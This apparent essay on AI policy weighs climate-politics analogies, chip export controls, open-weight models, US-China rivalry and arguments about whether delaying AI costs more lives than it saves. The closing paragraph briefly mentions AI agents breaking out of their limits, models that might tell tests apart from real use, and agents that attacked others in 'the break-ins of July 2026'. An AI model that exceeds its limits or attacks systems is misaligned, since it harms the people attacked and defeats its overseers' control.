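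Public pressure can restrain AI companies without a change of government. Raimi cites a report that local opposition has stopped or delayed about $156 billion of planned data centres in the United States. The protesters mostly want a say and a share of the benefits, much as people do when a company proposes a wind farm or a pipeline. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people worried about job losses and only 27% about AI that escapes control. A movement strong enough to get laws passed might therefore win protections for jobs and children but little that addresses catastrophe.

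*To Address AI Risks* is more hopeful about slow, ordinary politics. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as when the essay appeared, and few people then could see how the world would ever give up fossil fuels. Campaigners spent decades building organisations and relationships with politicians, which helped produce the American climate law of 2022, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay recommends building similar organisations for AI and winning small victories early. However, Congress cut back much of that climate law in 2025, and decades of campaigning may be too slow for a technology that changes within months.

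### Chips, open models and who can be stopped

No authority can compel the United States or China to limit AI, but a few countries can do a lot to stop everyone else. Climate change has billions of emitters, as *Notes from the other existential risk* observes, while AI has a handful of leading companies and perhaps one or two dozen states that matter.

Those companies all need advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. TSMC in Taiwan produces roughly 90% of the most advanced chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that chips designed by the American company Nvidia provided over 60% of the world's AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15%, though the sample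 covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total. Governments could count chips at a few factories, much as the ozone treaty's members counted CFCs.

Chips are easier to smuggle than uranium, and people can rent them from abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. China is also developing its own AI chips. The United States has used its control of chips mainly to stay ahead, which gives China a strong reason to escape that control and little reason to trust an agreement that depends on it.

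Control over chips matters most while only the companies with the largest computers can build dangerous models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shorten that period. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open, had lagged by an average of about seven months since 2023. The two estimates cover different models and periods, and both rely on standard tests, which may overstate the abilities of models trained with such tests in mind. Still, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be on thousands of private computers within a year, and nobody could recall the copies.

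In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies publish late or keep part of their work secret, and Gan accepts that foreign rivals can use what they publish. Open release also makes the technology available to people who want to misuse it, a risk that his model of loss of control does not cover.

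If the number of developers keeps growing, preventing dangerous models will become less practical. Researchers at GovAI, quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*, want societies to adapt as well, so that a dangerous model does less damage when someone misuses it. Climate campaigners long avoided discussing adaptation because it sounded like giving up, and poor countries are still short of money for it. For AI, adaptation could include fixing security flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Each country can do much of this alone and keep most of the benefit.

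The United States and China each want AI, particularly for military use, and this is a bigger obstacle to cooperation than each wanting the other to pay for safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that rivalry can lead governments to supervise their own laboratories more closely, while mistrust stops them from verifying each other's promises. Inspection is usually difficult, and would be especially so for AI because the same data centre may run both military and commercial software.

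*The IAEA Solution* describes a possible bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Nuclear diplomacy worked partly this way, with civilian reactors as the reward. A country that thinks it could win the AI race would want a much larger reward.

### If delay costs more than it saves

All of this assumes that governments should slow or restrict AI, but some people think the danger is overstated. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They expect people to keep control by ordinary means such as audits and security engineering, and they would rather make society resilient than limit who may build models. The investor Marc Andreessen,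 in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error and expects enormous gains in medicine, science and wages. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that government intervention would mostly protect the companies already in the lead.

AI's benefits make restraint harder to defend than it was for fossil fuels. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed coal would cure cancer. A country can replace a coal plant with solar panels and still have electricity, but it would have no substitute for a new medicine it gave up by restricting AI.

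Raimi answers that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify strong action, an argument the economist Martin Weitzman made about climate change. He adds that the worst climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some experts expect the worst AI risks within years. A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when this argument would justify delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 14,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower that chance by more than about 1 in 270.

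Both numbers are small, which helps Raimi's case. But both depend on the assumption that a year's delay makes AI safer at all. It would not if companies wasted the year, or if a careless rival used it to catch up. Germany's reactor closures also show that caution can do harm, because fear of a rare disaster led to more deaths from ordinary air pollution. And if AI greatly lengthened people's lives, a count of deaths would understate the harm of waiting.

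People disagree less about sharing the gains. Raimi suggests a new "token tax", presumably on the units of text that AI models process, or a change in how the US government taxes capital gains. Some of the money would go into a permanent fund, like the ones Norway and Alaska built with oil revenue. This would not require a treaty, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have called for such a fund. But most of the profits are in the United States, and an American fund would pay nothing to workers abroad, such as a clerk in Manila, who lose their jobs to American software.

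The view that the danger is overstated would gain support if agents became more capable yet broke out of their limits less often, including in tests they could not recognise as tests. It would also gain support if outside evaluators with full access correctly predicted a model's failures before its release, or if experiments showed that amateurs with the best models were no better at making a dangerous virus than amateurs with a search engine. The case against delay would also be stronger if patients were already living longer because of treatments that only the newest models could have found. The break-ins of July 2026 support each side on a different point. They did little lasting harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, but the companies that built the agents had not expected them to attack anyone.
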